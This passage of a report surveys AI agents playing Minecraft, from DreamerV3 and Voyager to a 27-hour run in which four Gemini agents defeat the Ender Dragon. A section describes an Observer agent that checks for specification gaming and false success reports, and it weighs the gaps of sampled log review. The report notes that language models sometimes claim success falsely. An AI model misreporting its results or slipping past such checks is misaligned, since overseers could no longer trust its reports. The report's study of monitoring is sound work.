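| VPT (2022) | Human play, then 194,000 hours of practice | Keyboard and mouse | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 (2023–2025) | 1,400 hours of practice | Simplified crafting, faster block breaking | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | Keyboard and mouse | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

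The Nature paper describes DreamerV3 as the first known algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". Human data means recordings of people playing, and a curriculum is a training plan that moves an agent from easier tasks to harder ones. Without these qualifiers the claim would be false, because VPT and the 2021 competition entries had already collected diamonds.

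WinOrGoHome's agent comes closest to challenging even the qualified claim. Kanervisto and colleagues describe it as trained entirely by reinforcement learning and mention no human recordings. The clearest difference is that its designers tailored the actions and rewards to Minecraft, while DreamerV3 used the same general settings as for its other tasks. Hafner and colleagues also make this distinction, writing that earlier approaches needed human data or "domain-specific heuristics", meaning rules of thumb made for one game. But DreamerV3 also benefited from changes to the game, so the two differ in degree.

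Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4 the first agent to obtain diamonds "purely from offline data, without environment interaction". It learned from a fixed set of recordings, all produced by people. DreamerV3 had no human examples and learned by playing the game. Neither result shows that an agent can learn to obtain diamonds when it has no human examples and cannot practice in the game.

### Whether rewards for intermediate items are human guidance

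DreamerV3 had no recordings to copy, but someone who knew the game had picked 12 useful items, out of more than 400, for it to collect. Hafner told Scientific American that Dreamer improves "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". That is accurate only with the word "exactly", because the list of items was a form of human instruction.

The agent depended heavily on this list because the return formula discounts later rewards. A reward one minute away, or 1,200 steps, counts for 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 3%, of its full value. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for less than one part in 10³¹. If only the diamond had been rewarded, the agent would have had almost no reason to chop a tree rather than wander aimlessly. The intermediate rewards divide the task into stretches short enough for the method to handle.

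A list of items still helps much less than a demonstration. It does not explain how to recognize a tree, where to find iron or how to survive a fall. The agent also had to discover how many of each item it needed. It got a point for its first plank and nothing for later ones, but a crafting table requires several. The three rival methods had the same list and never found a diamond, so the rewards alone do not account for DreamerV3's success.

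The agent learned without human data, but it did have human guidance, because people specified the intermediate goals and the agent worked out how to reach them.

Dreamer 4 received more help. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated) notes that the agent's policy started as an imitation of human players and that its rewards were specific to Minecraft. During the test, the agent also received a fixed sequence of prompts, one for each task on the way to a diamond. Dreamer 4's researchers list finding these intermediate goals automatically as future work.

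### Progress beyond diamonds

Mining a diamond was still a standard test in October 2026. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for agents, uses two long Minecraft tasks, mining a diamond from scratch and killing the Ender Dragon. The diamond task has 10 milestones, and the dragon task adds 14 more, including obsidian, blaze rods and Eyes of Ender. In their review of earlier work that month, Faldor and colleagues credit DreamerV3 with reaching diamonds and list no reinforcement learning agent that had gone further than diamond tools.

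Even with a reward for each of the 14 further milestones, DreamerV3 would have to reach each one by chance before it could learn from the reward. An agent that finds a diamond in one episode out of 250 would very rarely get to practice anything after that. DreamerV3's episodes also ended at death or after half an hour, whereas the Gemini agents died hundreds of times and needed more than a day.

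## Language-model agents that write programs and keep them as skills

A large language model learns about Minecraft from its training text before it plays. It can state that mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which DreamerV3 had to learn by trial and error. In 2023, several research groups built agents that use this knowledge. The model picks the next goal, then writes a program to reach it or chooses from a set of ready-made actions. In most of these agents, the model's parameters stay fixed during play. The agent saves what it learns as text or code that the model can read later.

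Learning of this kind takes little computing power. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports training its agent in two days on one machine with 32 processor cores, compared with 6,480 days of graphics-processor time for VPT. The two-day figure excludes the training of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that does the agent's planning.

### How Voyager works

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes its own programs and keeps the ones that work. Voyager runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 for minor tasks, and plays through Mineflayer. It works from text alone because the version of GPT-4 available at the time could not take images.

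Voyager has no fixed target such as a diamond. Its instructions ask GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible, and the agent repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's situation, along with lists of the tasks completed and failed so far, and proposes one new task. The researchers call this the automatic curriculum.
2. The agent looks up the five stored programs most relevant to the task.
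3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, which can call the stored ones.
4. The program runs in the game and returns progress messages and any error messages.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 reads the player's new situation and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, this copy suggests what to change.
6. A successful program goes into the skill library. After a failure, the agent returns to step 2 with the feedback. After four failed rounds, it puts the task on the failed list and moves on.

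### One skill from proposal to reuse

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to craft a stone shovel, and the game log showed that the player needed two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 revised the program to count the sticks first. If there are too few, the new version counts the planks, chops an acacia log if necessary, and makes the planks, then the sticks, then the shovel.

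A copy of GPT-4 checks the program by looking for a stone shovel in the inventory, so nobody has to write a test for stone shovels in advance. If the shovel is there, the program is ready to store.

GPT-3.5 then describes the program in at most six sentences. Another OpenAI model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the program under these numbers.

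For each new task, GPT-3.5 first writes general advice on how to do it. The agent also converts this advice and the latest game feedback into numbers, then retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest. In 309 test cases, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

GPT-4 receives the code of all five programs and can build on it. One stored program smelts five pieces of raw iron. It first checks the inventory for a furnace and, if there isn't one, calls a separate program that crafts one. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to rewrite the whole sequence for every new item.

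### What the researchers supplied

The researchers gave GPT-4 eight helper functions to use with the Mineflayer library. These are for exploring until something is found, mining, crafting, smelting, placing items, killing creatures, putting items into a chest, and taking them out. Killing a pig takes one line of code because the helper chases the pig, attacks it and picks up the meat.

The prompts also contained some knowledge of the game, for example that iron ore is usually underground. They limited searches for blocks to a distance of 32 blocks and added "Do not cheat". They barred GPT-4 from writing code that waits for game events, which made it harder for a program to respond to a sudden attack.

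The curriculum's prompt to GPT-4 included the player's health and hunger only after the agent had completed 15 tasks. The checker had worked examples to follow, including one in which a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof of killing a zombie.

The researchers also softened the penalty for dying. When Voyager died, it came back near the closest ground and kept its inventory, so it never had to race back for lost equipment, a task that took up much of the Gemini agents' effort.

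### How well Voyager played

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. It found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. On average it made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21.

The next-best method, AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into smaller ones, needed 92, 94 and 135 rounds. Two other methods, ReAct and Reflexion, never made a wooden tool. All three were weak comparisons, however, because they were developed for text tasks and the researchers had to adapt them to Minecraft themselves.

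Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, after 102 rounds. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

It did better when it had a specific goal. In a second test, the researchers put the player in a new world with an empty inventory and set four tasks, allowing 50 rounds for each. GPT-4 broke each task into smaller steps. Voyager kept the skill library from its earlier runs, and the researchers also tested AutoGPT with that library.

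| Successes in three attempts | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voyager without its library | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The skill library mostly saved time. Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with it and 26 to 36 without it. The results without the library are surprising, because that version had never made a diamond tool in the exploration test. Three attempts are too few to be sure, but a clear goal may have helped at least as much as the stored skills.

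### Which parts mattered

The researchers also removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found:

- With tasks in random order, it found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came up before the player had the tools for them.
- Without the checker, it found 73% fewer. The agent no longer had a good way to decide whether to retry or move on.
- With GPT-4 writing the programs, it found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.
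- Without the skill library, it kept pace early on and then tended to stall.

A handwritten curriculum also did worse than the automatic one, but the test favored the automatic one. The researchers scored the variety of items found, and the handwritten curriculum was a ten-step route to a single diamond.

Voyager's remaining mistakes came from GPT-4. The curriculum sometimes called for a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. Programs tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The checker once did not count a spider's string as evidence that the player had beaten the spider.

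### Good plans and unreliable hands

Voyager relies on Mineflayer for walking and aiming. Other groups built agents that still act through the keyboard and mouse. In these agents, the language model gives short instructions to a controller, a policy trained to carry out simple tasks from the screen image.

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), from a separate team, presents an agent of this type called DEPS. The language model writes a plan as a list of subgoals. If the controller fails at one, the agent describes the situation in text, and the model explains what went wrong and revises the plan. For example, if the player tried to mine a block with a wooden pickaxe, the model may explain that the block needs a stone one.

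Sometimes the player could pursue several subgoals next. A small neural network, the selector, then estimates how many steps each would take from the current position. If *h*(*g*) is the estimate for subgoal *g*, the agent picks that subgoal with probability

e^(−*h*(*g*)) / Σ e^(−*h*(*g*′))

where the sum runs over all the available subgoals. Nearer ones are therefore much more likely. A player who needs both coal and iron takes whichever ore is closer.

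DEPS succeeded in 49% of attempts on average across 71 Overworld tasks, compared with 26% for the best rival planner using the same controller. On the most basic tasks, revising plans as many times as the model's memory allowed raised the success rate to 80%, from 29% with no revisions. But the agent obtained a diamond in only 0.59% of ten-minute attempts.

The team traced most of the failures on hard tasks to the controller. The same planner obtained a diamond 50% of the time in a text-only version of Minecraft, which keeps the recipes and mining rules but requires no movement. If the two tests are comparable, the controller successfully carried out only about one in 85 sound plans for a diamond.

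### Scripts in place of a trained controller

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in Ghost in the Minecraft (GITM) by replacing the controller with scripts. The agent chooses from nine actions, such as "explore", "approach" and "dig down". People wrote the code for each action, including a search algorithm that finds a path around obstacles. The agent receives distances and block types from the simulator instead of an image, and the scripts let it mine only what is in its line of sight.

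GPT-3.5 plans by looking up the target item in recipes and text from the Minecraft Wiki. It lists the materials and tools the item requires, then does the same for each of those until it reaches things that have no prerequisites. After the agent has achieved a goal five times, the model summarizes the five action sequences into one reference plan for later use.

GITM obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 67.5% of 40 games. Zhu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by adding the parts one at a time.

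| Parts in use | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| Plus breaking goals into subgoals | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus feedback from the game | 20% | 5% |
| Plus wiki text and recipes | 57.5% | 35% |
| Plus memory of successful plans | 95% | 67.5% |

The written knowledge raised the rate for diamonds sevenfold, the largest proportional gain. It gave the planner details such as how deep to dig. GPT-3.5 had learned something about Minecraft in training, but evidently not enough to do without a reference text.

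Zhu and colleagues compare GITM's 67.5% with VPT's 20%, but VPT had to play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. GITM also had faster block breaking, a change the DreamerV3 team had made too. The result shows how far a language model can get when it doesn't have to handle movement and control itself.

Zhu and colleagues also report that GITM was the first agent to obtain every item in the Overworld technology tree. They counted 262 items, leaving out those that require trading with villagers, opening treasure chests or finding special structures. An item counted as obtained if the agent got it at least once in up to 200 games. The agent made rabbit stew once in 200 games and an enchanting table in 4% of games.

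### Remembering what worked

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), from the team that built DEPS, kept the keyboard and mouse controls and added a memory. The agent stores each successful plan with the task and a picture of the player's surroundings at the time. For a new task, the language model works backward from the goal to find subgoals, retrieves plans for them, and favors those recorded in surroundings like the current ones. Before acting, it checks each new plan by working out what the inventory would contain after every step.

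On the same group of diamond tasks, JARVIS-1 succeeded in 9.0% of attempts and DEPS, which lacks JARVIS-1's memory, in 2.4%. JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of 20-minute games and 12.5% of hour-long ones, while VPT's rate rose only from 2.5% to 3%. When a pickaxe broke during a long stretch underground, JARVIS-1 planned a replacement, but VPT tended to carry on with the wrong tool.

The controller was still the weak point. The team found that it often failed to carry out the short instructions involved in getting diamonds, even when the plan was right. The agent started the diamond tasks with an iron axe, which speeds up chopping wood but cannot mine ore.

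*Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) stores failures as well as successes, so the model can compare its current situation with attempts that went wrong. It also represents the game's recipes as a graph, with arrows from each material to the items made from it. A standard sorting method turns the relevant part of the graph into an ordered list of everything the player needs.

Optimus-1 uses STEVE-1 as its controller. It succeeded in 11.6% of attempts at diamond tasks, compared with 9.0% for JARVIS-1 and 17.0% for human players. The gap with human players was much wider on iron tasks, where Optimus-1 succeeded in 47% of attempts and humans in 86%.

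### Taking the language model out of the game

In *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a language model only once, before their agent, Plan4MC, began to play. ChatGPT listed what each skill requires, uses up and produces. An entry might record that a stone pickaxe uses three cobblestones and two sticks and requires a crafting table nearby. During the game, an ordinary search program uses these entries to make a plan, and replans after every step.

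The agent learned its skills by reinforcement learning, without human recordings. Finding an object and using it are separate skills, because an agent that never gets close to a tree can't earn the reward for chopping one. The agent learned a single exploration skill by being rewarded for covering new ground, and it uses that skill to find every kind of object on the surface. Crafting takes a single action.

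Planning without a language model during the game helped most on long tasks. On ten tasks involving iron ore, Plan4MC succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 3% when ChatGPT planned during the game using the same learned skills. On tasks with animals and monsters, which mostly take fewer than ten steps, Plan4MC succeeded 32% of the time and ChatGPT 25%. ChatGPT occasionally made planning mistakes, and longer tasks gave it more chances to make them.

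The table shows how far each of the six agents got and what help it had. It is not a ranking, because the agents' tasks, time limits and starting equipment differed.

| Agent | How it acts | Main parts people supplied | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | JavaScript through Mineflayer | Eight helper functions, prompts with rules and examples | Diamond tools in 1 of 3 exploration runs |
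| DEPS | Subgoals for a trained controller | Example plans, recordings to train the controller | Diamond in 0.59% of attempts |
| GITM | Nine scripted actions | The scripts, wiki text, recipes | All 262 chosen Overworld items at least once |
| Plan4MC | Skills learned by reinforcement learning | Types of skill, training rewards | Iron pickaxe |
| JARVIS-1 | Subgoals for a trained controller | A pool of practice tasks | Diamond pickaxe in 12.5% of hour-long games |
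| Optimus-1 | Subgoals for STEVE-1 | Extra knowledge for some long practice tasks | 11.6% success on diamond tasks |

### Several agents at once

JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 filled their memories faster by running many copies of the agent in parallel. The copies shared what they recorded but were not designed to talk to each other or divide up a task.

Other projects studied agents that interact. In their review of earlier work, Faldor and colleagues cite Project Sid, a 2024 many-agent simulation by the company Altera, and a 2025 framework by White and others for language-model agents that collaborate. They describe both as research on coordination and social behavior, and credit neither with finishing the game.

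### Why the results stayed in the Overworld

Faldor and colleagues observe that the long tasks reported in this line of work center on the Overworld's technology tree. One reason is that researchers tested DEPS and JARVIS-1 only on tasks involving items that a player can get in the Overworld. Most games lasted between a few minutes and an hour, which left little time for anything beyond diamonds.

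GITM could not have reached the dragon in its test worlds. Zhu and colleagues had switched off generated structures such as villages and strongholds, and the portals to the End are found only in strongholds.

Voyager's prompts required its curriculum to avoid tasks that involved building or placing things, because the checker could not verify the results visually. This ruled out a Nether portal. Voyager built one in a separate demonstration, in which people looked at the structure and told the agent what to correct. In one of its exploration runs it picked up an ender pearl, but it never collected a blaze rod.

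Reliability was a further obstacle. GITM obtained obsidian in only 25% of games, and a Nether portal needs more than one block of it. After building the portal, an agent would still have to survive the Nether.

A skill library stores methods, so an agent has to keep the locations of portals and supplies elsewhere. Voyager's library held only code, and its prompt listed the chests the agent had seen, with their coordinates.

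By the fall of 2026, agents built on newer models had progressed further in the game. The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* reached 16 of the 24 milestones in its dragon task. Two community projects reported killing the dragon, and the Gemini agents killed it using helper functions they had written.

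## What the Gemini 4 Argon agents were given

Faldor and colleagues gave the Gemini agents no helper functions, so the agents had to write their own. They could draw on the model's training, the Mineflayer library and its pathfinder, and the tools, instructions and game server that the researchers set up.

| Source | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|
| The model, Gemini 4 Argon | Knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer; the ability to plan, write programs and fix them |
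| The library | Exact positions of blocks and creatures; commands for moving, digging, crafting, fighting and chatting; route planning |
| The researchers | A one-paragraph objective and general instructions; private and shared memory, a code workspace, web search and context compaction; the world and its settings |

The library, the tools and the instructions together form the harness, the software and text around a model that allow it to act.

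### One turn of the loop

Each agent controlled one player and repeated the same cycle throughout the run:

1. The agent writes a JavaScript program for the next piece of work.
2. A Mineflayer bot, the software that logs in to the game as a player, runs the program.
3. The program finishes, fails with an error or runs out of time.
4. The agent receives text about what happened.
5. The agent uses this text to write the next program.

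An agent that needs iron might write a program to check that the player is carrying a stone pickaxe, look up the nearest iron ore, walk there, dig it out and print the number of pieces collected. If the player has no pickaxe, the program can stop and print that instead, and the agent's next program can make one. If the agent misspells an item's name, it gets an error message and has to correct the code. Of the 2,783 programs in the run, 22% ended in an error.

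Each agent wrote around 700 programs, or one every 2 minutes and 21 seconds on average. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and a program was running about 40% of the time. If the 40% is an average across the four agents, the mean program ran for about 56 seconds, well above the median, so a minority of programs must have run much longer than the rest.

The same figures imply an average gap of about 85 seconds between programs, while the agent read the results and wrote more code. Over the whole run, each player would have spent about 16 hours with no program controlling it. A standard Minecraft server keeps running during these gaps, so night can fall and monsters can attack a player that can't fight back until the next program starts.

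Short programs let an agent change course more often, but each one adds another gap. A long program avoids those gaps but may keep running after its plan no longer fits the situation.

### What the model brought

Faldor and colleagues present the run as a test of whether a general-purpose coding agent can turn existing knowledge into working programs and teamwork over a day-long task, rather than whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. The agents did not have to discover, for example, that Eyes of Ender lead to a stronghold or which Mineflayer command makes a player dig.

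Unlike the planner in Ghost in the Minecraft, the Gemini agents started without recipes or wiki text from the researchers, although they could search the web.

Every action had to go through Mineflayer, so Argon's knowledge of that library mattered as much as its knowledge of the game. The library has been public for years, with a manual, tutorials and example programs. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the documentation from the open-source group that maintains it, lists a dozen projects built on the library, including Voyager, and links to hundreds more. Argon's training data may therefore have included other people's solutions to some of the same programming problems.

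### What the library supplied

Mineflayer tracks blocks, creatures, and the player's health and inventory. Its commands let a program dig, build, attack, craft, use chests and send chat messages. PrismarineJS advertises that a program can find any block in milliseconds, while a person might dig for an hour.

The commands leave the decisions to the program, but other programmers have published add-ons that handle some of those decisions. PrismarineJS lists add-ons for fighting, eating automatically, putting on armor, aiming a bow and collecting blocks.

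Faldor and colleagues name only one add-on, the pathfinder, and say the agents received it. The agents therefore had ready-made code for getting to a place, but had to write their own for fighting and staying alive.

#### How the pathfinder chooses a route

The documentation for the add-on, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, describes its method as an optimized version of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route. A\* builds up many partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

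*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *n* is the position a partial route has reached, *g*(*n*) is the cost of getting there, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate must never be higher than the true remaining cost, or the algorithm might drop the best route because its estimated total cost is too high.

In Minecraft a route can also go through a wall or over a gap, since players can remove and place blocks. The pathfinder adds a cost for each block the player has to break or place, then compares these routes with the ones that go around. It will tunnel through a hill if the way around is long enough. By default it can also

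- jump across gaps, swim and sprint;
- climb by stacking blocks under the player's feet;
- drop up to four blocks, or any distance into water;
- plan a new route when the terrain changes.

By default, it also avoids breaking blocks that touch water or lava, which could flood the tunnel, and digging under sand or gravel, which could fall on the player. It allows a drop only if there is something to land on, which is useful on the islands of the End.

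The pathfinder can't use ladders, and its code for opening gates is off by default because it is unreliable. It avoids a particular kind of monster only if a program has put that kind on a list. It also needs a destination. It can take a player to a fortress at known coordinates, but an agent that hasn't found the fortress has to decide where to look.

### Tools for a long job

According to Faldor and colleagues, the agents ran on dedicated cloud machines with the tools they use for software work, which are not specific to Minecraft.

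One of these tools was context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and 700 programs and their results make a lot of text. Compaction replaces the older text with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working, but some detail is lost. For example, a summary might record that the team has a chest of spare armor but leave out its coordinates.

The agents could keep such details in memory instead. Each one had private notes, and all four could read and write a shared set.

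Shared notes and the game's chat also helped the agents work as a team. Chat suits urgent messages, such as a request for help from a player under attack, while notes are better for facts that teammates may need to look up later, such as the position of a portal. Nobody assigned roles, so the agents had to use chat and notes to decide who would do what.

Each agent could keep and develop programs in the code workspace between turns. The game programs ran in a separate environment. They could control only the agent's own player and could not write files or start other processes.

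### Web search and the missing network requests

The agents also had a web search tool. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the game programs contacted another computer over the internet while running. This rules out some kinds of outside help, such as downloading a finished dragon-fighting script in the middle of the game or sending the game's data to another service for advice.

The finding does not show that the agents played without looking anything up, because an agent used web search as a separate tool between programs. It could have read a guide to the dragon fight and written the advice into its next program, which would then have run without any network request. Only a record of the searches would show how much the agents relied on the web.

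Search would probably have added little to Argon's knowledge of the basic rules, but it could have been more useful for solving an obscure Mineflayer error or finding a map. Several websites show the strongholds and fortresses in any Minecraft world if the user enters its seed. Minecraft has a command that displays the seed, but ordinary players on a server can't use it when cheats are off. Faldor and colleagues add that none of the game programs used a server command.

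### What the instructions contained

Faldor and colleagues gave the agents a one-paragraph objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, and general instructions about how to work. They included no instructions about the game. They did not tell the agents to make iron armor before entering the Nether, to destroy the End crystals first, or how many eyes of ender to collect.

General instructions can still make a large difference. Over 27 hours, advice to check results or write things down could prevent many repeated mistakes. Because Argon worked with instructions that people had written, the run does not show how the model would have done with the objective alone.

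Developers often improve such instructions by watching an agent fail and adding a line to prevent the same failure. Faldor and colleagues report that this was the first run they launched, so they had no earlier attempts with this setup to learn from.

Voyager used the same library, but its researchers also supplied a curriculum and a skill library. The Gemini agents had neither, so they had to decide for themselves what to do next and which code to keep.

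Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4 to use their helper functions in place of Mineflayer's own commands for digging, crafting and attacking. Two of those helpers relied on further add-ons, one for collecting blocks and one for fighting, so a single line of Voyager's code could draw on several layers of other people's work. The Gemini agents had to write any command that convenient themselves.

However, Voyager used a less capable model and had no web search. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell from their results how much a curriculum or a skill library helps.

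### The world and the server

The agents played Java Edition, the original Minecraft for computers and the only edition that Mineflayer works with. They used version 1.20.4, which Mojang released in December 2023, on Easy difficulty in a world generated from a random seed.

Cheat commands were off. With them on, a player can create any item, teleport, or locate the nearest stronghold, and so skip most of the work. The normal penalty for dying also applied, unlike in Voyager's runs.

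The server saved the world every five minutes. After a crash or other interruption, it restarted from the last save and lost anything that had happened since. It restarted six times, so if every save worked as intended, the restarts erased at most half an hour of play in total.

Going back to a save removes recent gains, such as iron mined in the last few minutes, but it can also undo a death in lava. The agents' notes were outside the game and did not go back with it, so an agent could have a note about a chest that no longer existed. To recover, it had to check the world again and correct its notes.

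### The Observer and the researchers

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the game but did not play. The researchers told it to check the other agents' claims and to report specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as worded by exploiting a flaw. For example, an agent that found a way to run Minecraft's "kill" command on the dragon would have met the stated objective without beating the game.

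Claims needed checking because language models sometimes report success when a task has failed. A false report could also mislead other agents. If one wrongly wrote in the shared notes that a portal was ready, another might walk a long way to use it.

The researchers could watch the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop the game at any time. They report that they had no cause to intervene, so the agents played without human help.

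The system recorded every program, message and game event, and the researchers later read a sample of the logs. Neither they nor the Observer found any cheating or specification gaming. This is stronger evidence against some kinds of cheating than others.

Some kinds of improper program leave an obvious trace in the code. With a complete record, a researcher can search all 2,783 programs for server commands or network requests, and finding none is strong evidence that there were none. To catch subtler kinds, someone has to read the program and understand what it was for, and reviewers who read only a sample can miss them. Suppose reviewers read 100 programs chosen at random and found nothing wrong. If they would have recognized every case, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the programs, or roughly 80, were improper.

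The Observer covered more of the run than the human reviewers did, but it was also an AI agent and could make mistakes. The restrictions on the game programs were more reliable because they did not depend on anyone noticing a problem. They did not cover the agents' other tools, so an agent could still write files in its workspace, though not from inside the game. The evidence of what agents did in their workspaces comes from the Observer and the logs.

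## How the 27-hour run went

The four agents played under the names janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the End about halfway through the run. The table shows how long after the first program the team first reached each milestone, and the time since the previous milestone.

| Milestone | Time into the run | Time since the previous milestone |
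|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0h06 | 6 min |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0h14 | 8 min |
| Flint and steel | 1h04 | 50 min |
| Nether portal lit | 1h42 | 38 min |
| Nether fortress found | 2h57 | 1h15 |
| Ender pearls | 3h06 | 9 min |
| Blaze rods | 4h17 | 1h11 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10h43 | 6h26 |
| End portal lit | 13h17 | 2h34 |
| Arrival in the End | 13h33 | 16 min |
| Last of the ten crystals destroyed | 26h34 | 13h01 |
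| Ender Dragon dead | 27h14 | 40 min |

Two of these intervals make up 71% of the run: the six and a half hours between getting blaze rods and crafting Eyes of Ender, and the thirteen hours between arriving in the End and destroying the last crystal. Crafting an eye takes a moment and a punch destroys a crystal, so most of that time went to staying alive, replacing lost items and working out what to do.

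### Roles and the Nether portal

Ten minutes into the run, when the team already had stone tools, janesick proposed a division of labor in the chat. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" After that, gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint while bulicame went underground for diamonds. Meanwhile, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal.

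In a village near the starting point, auratian found 55 blocks of lava, far more than the team needed to make the ten blocks of obsidian for a portal frame. The team made the village its first base and built the portal there. After gyldenia supplied the flint and buckets, janesick finished the frame, and auratian lit it two seconds later.

### Pearls from inside a low shelter

In the Nether, the team split up to collect the two ingredients of an Eye of Ender. While janesick looked for a fortress and its blazes, the other three agents hunted Endermen in a warped forest, where these monsters are common.

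The agents built shelters two blocks high, tall enough for a player but too low for an Enderman, which is nearly three blocks tall. They provoked Endermen by looking out at them. Each one teleported toward the player, so the agents could fight it from cover and did not have to chase it.

By 5h30 the agents had put 15 pearls in a shared chest, enough for the portal's twelve sockets. They now lacked only blaze powder.

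### Six hours to bring blaze powder home

The agents got their first blaze rods at 4h17. They had built a shelter, which they named the South Pillbox, beside the blaze spawner, the block in the fortress that keeps producing blazes. Getting the blaze powder back to the Overworld was harder than getting the rods and took more than six hours.

On one trip janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of powder, enough for a full set of eyes. Another time a Ghast, a floating monster that shoots explosive fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items. A Ghast also blew a gap in the bridge the agents had built across a lava lake, and they patched it with basalt.

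The agents tried to draw rules from these losses. After the fireball destroyed the items, auratian posted a lesson for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. Their general instructions included recording lessons so that they would not hit the same obstacle twice.

### Calculating where the stronghold was

The team had its first eyes of ender at 10h43, and three minutes later janesick had worked out where to take them. A thrown eye flies only a short way, so one throw shows the direction of the nearest stronghold but not the distance. Two throws from different places give two lines, and the stronghold should be near the point where they cross. This method uses few eyes, which saves blaze powder.

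To measure each direction, janesick's program threw an eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds. Minecraft gives horizontal positions as *x* and *z*, and height as *y*. If the throws start at (*x*₁, *z*₁) and (*x*₂, *z*₂) and the eyes travel in directions (*u*₁, *v*₁) and (*u*₂, *v*₂), the lines cross where

- *x*₁ + *t*₁*u*₁ = *x*₂ + *t*₂*u*₂
- *z*₁ + *t*₁*v*₁ = *z*₂ + *t*₂*v*₂

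The unknowns *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the distances from each starting point to the crossing. Two equations are enough to find both unless the lines are parallel, which the program checked for before dividing.

The first throw started at (17.5, −164.526), in the direction (0.323733, −0.946149). The solution put the crossing about 1,280.4 blocks along that line:

- *x* = 17.5 + 1,280.4 × 0.323733 ≈ 432
- *z* = −164.526 − 1,280.4 × 0.946149 ≈ −1,376

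A block is one meter, so the crossing was about 1.3 km from the village. The portal room turned out to be at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from the crossing (31 along one axis and 30 along the other).

#### Why the estimate was 43 blocks off

The coordinates show that the 43-block gap comes from where the game aims the eye, not from janesick's measurement. At that range, a miss that large would require an error of about two degrees in the measured direction, and janesick's error was far smaller.

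Minecraft divides its world into chunks, columns of terrain 16 blocks wide and 16 blocks long. Since 432 is 27 × 16 and −1,376 is −86 × 16, the crossing is exactly at the corner of a chunk. A random point with whole-number coordinates would have a 1 in 256 chance of landing on a corner. *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner*, a player's report in the bug tracker run by Mojang, the game's developer, explains the match. In versions from 1.19 onward, including 1.20.4, which the agents played, eyes fly toward the corner of the chunk that contains the stronghold's staircase. The line from the first throw passes within about 0.015 blocks of that corner.

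The staircase is four blocks from the corner along each axis, at (436, −1372), so janesick's estimate was less than six blocks from it. The portal room is in another part of the stronghold, also about 43 blocks from the staircase. Eyes of ender led to the portal until version 1.9 of the game. A player reported the change in *Eye of Ender (and /locate Stronghold) not centered on stronghold portal anymore*, and Mojang closed the report as "Works As Intended".

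The eyes didn't show how deep the stronghold was either, because in these versions they always lead to height 0, according to mojira.dev's *Eye of ender doesn't point toward correct y-level of stronghold*. The portal room was at height −30, so the agents still had to find it underground.

Human players know the technique well. In *Shifting Strongholds Unpredictable world gen to save speedruns*, a post on Minecraft's feedback site, a player complains that speedrunners throw two eyes and use a calculator, which turns the search into "a math problem". The agents probably did not invent the method, but they had to write a program that measured the eyes' flight and solved the equations.

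### Twelve eyes in the water

The team then had to carry the eyes 1.3 km. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, 8 meters from bulicame. The team had five minutes to pick up the dropped eyes.

Both janesick and auratian told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would disappear. With two and a half minutes left, bulicame picked up all twelve. At 13h17 it reported that the End portal was lit.

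The team had again given one player a full set, as it had when janesick burned while carrying the twelve portions of powder. Splitting the eyes among several players would have reduced the loss from any one death, but the team would still have been delayed, because the portal stays closed until every socket is full. The rescue worked because a teammate was nearby and knew exactly where to look.

### Learning to survive the dragon

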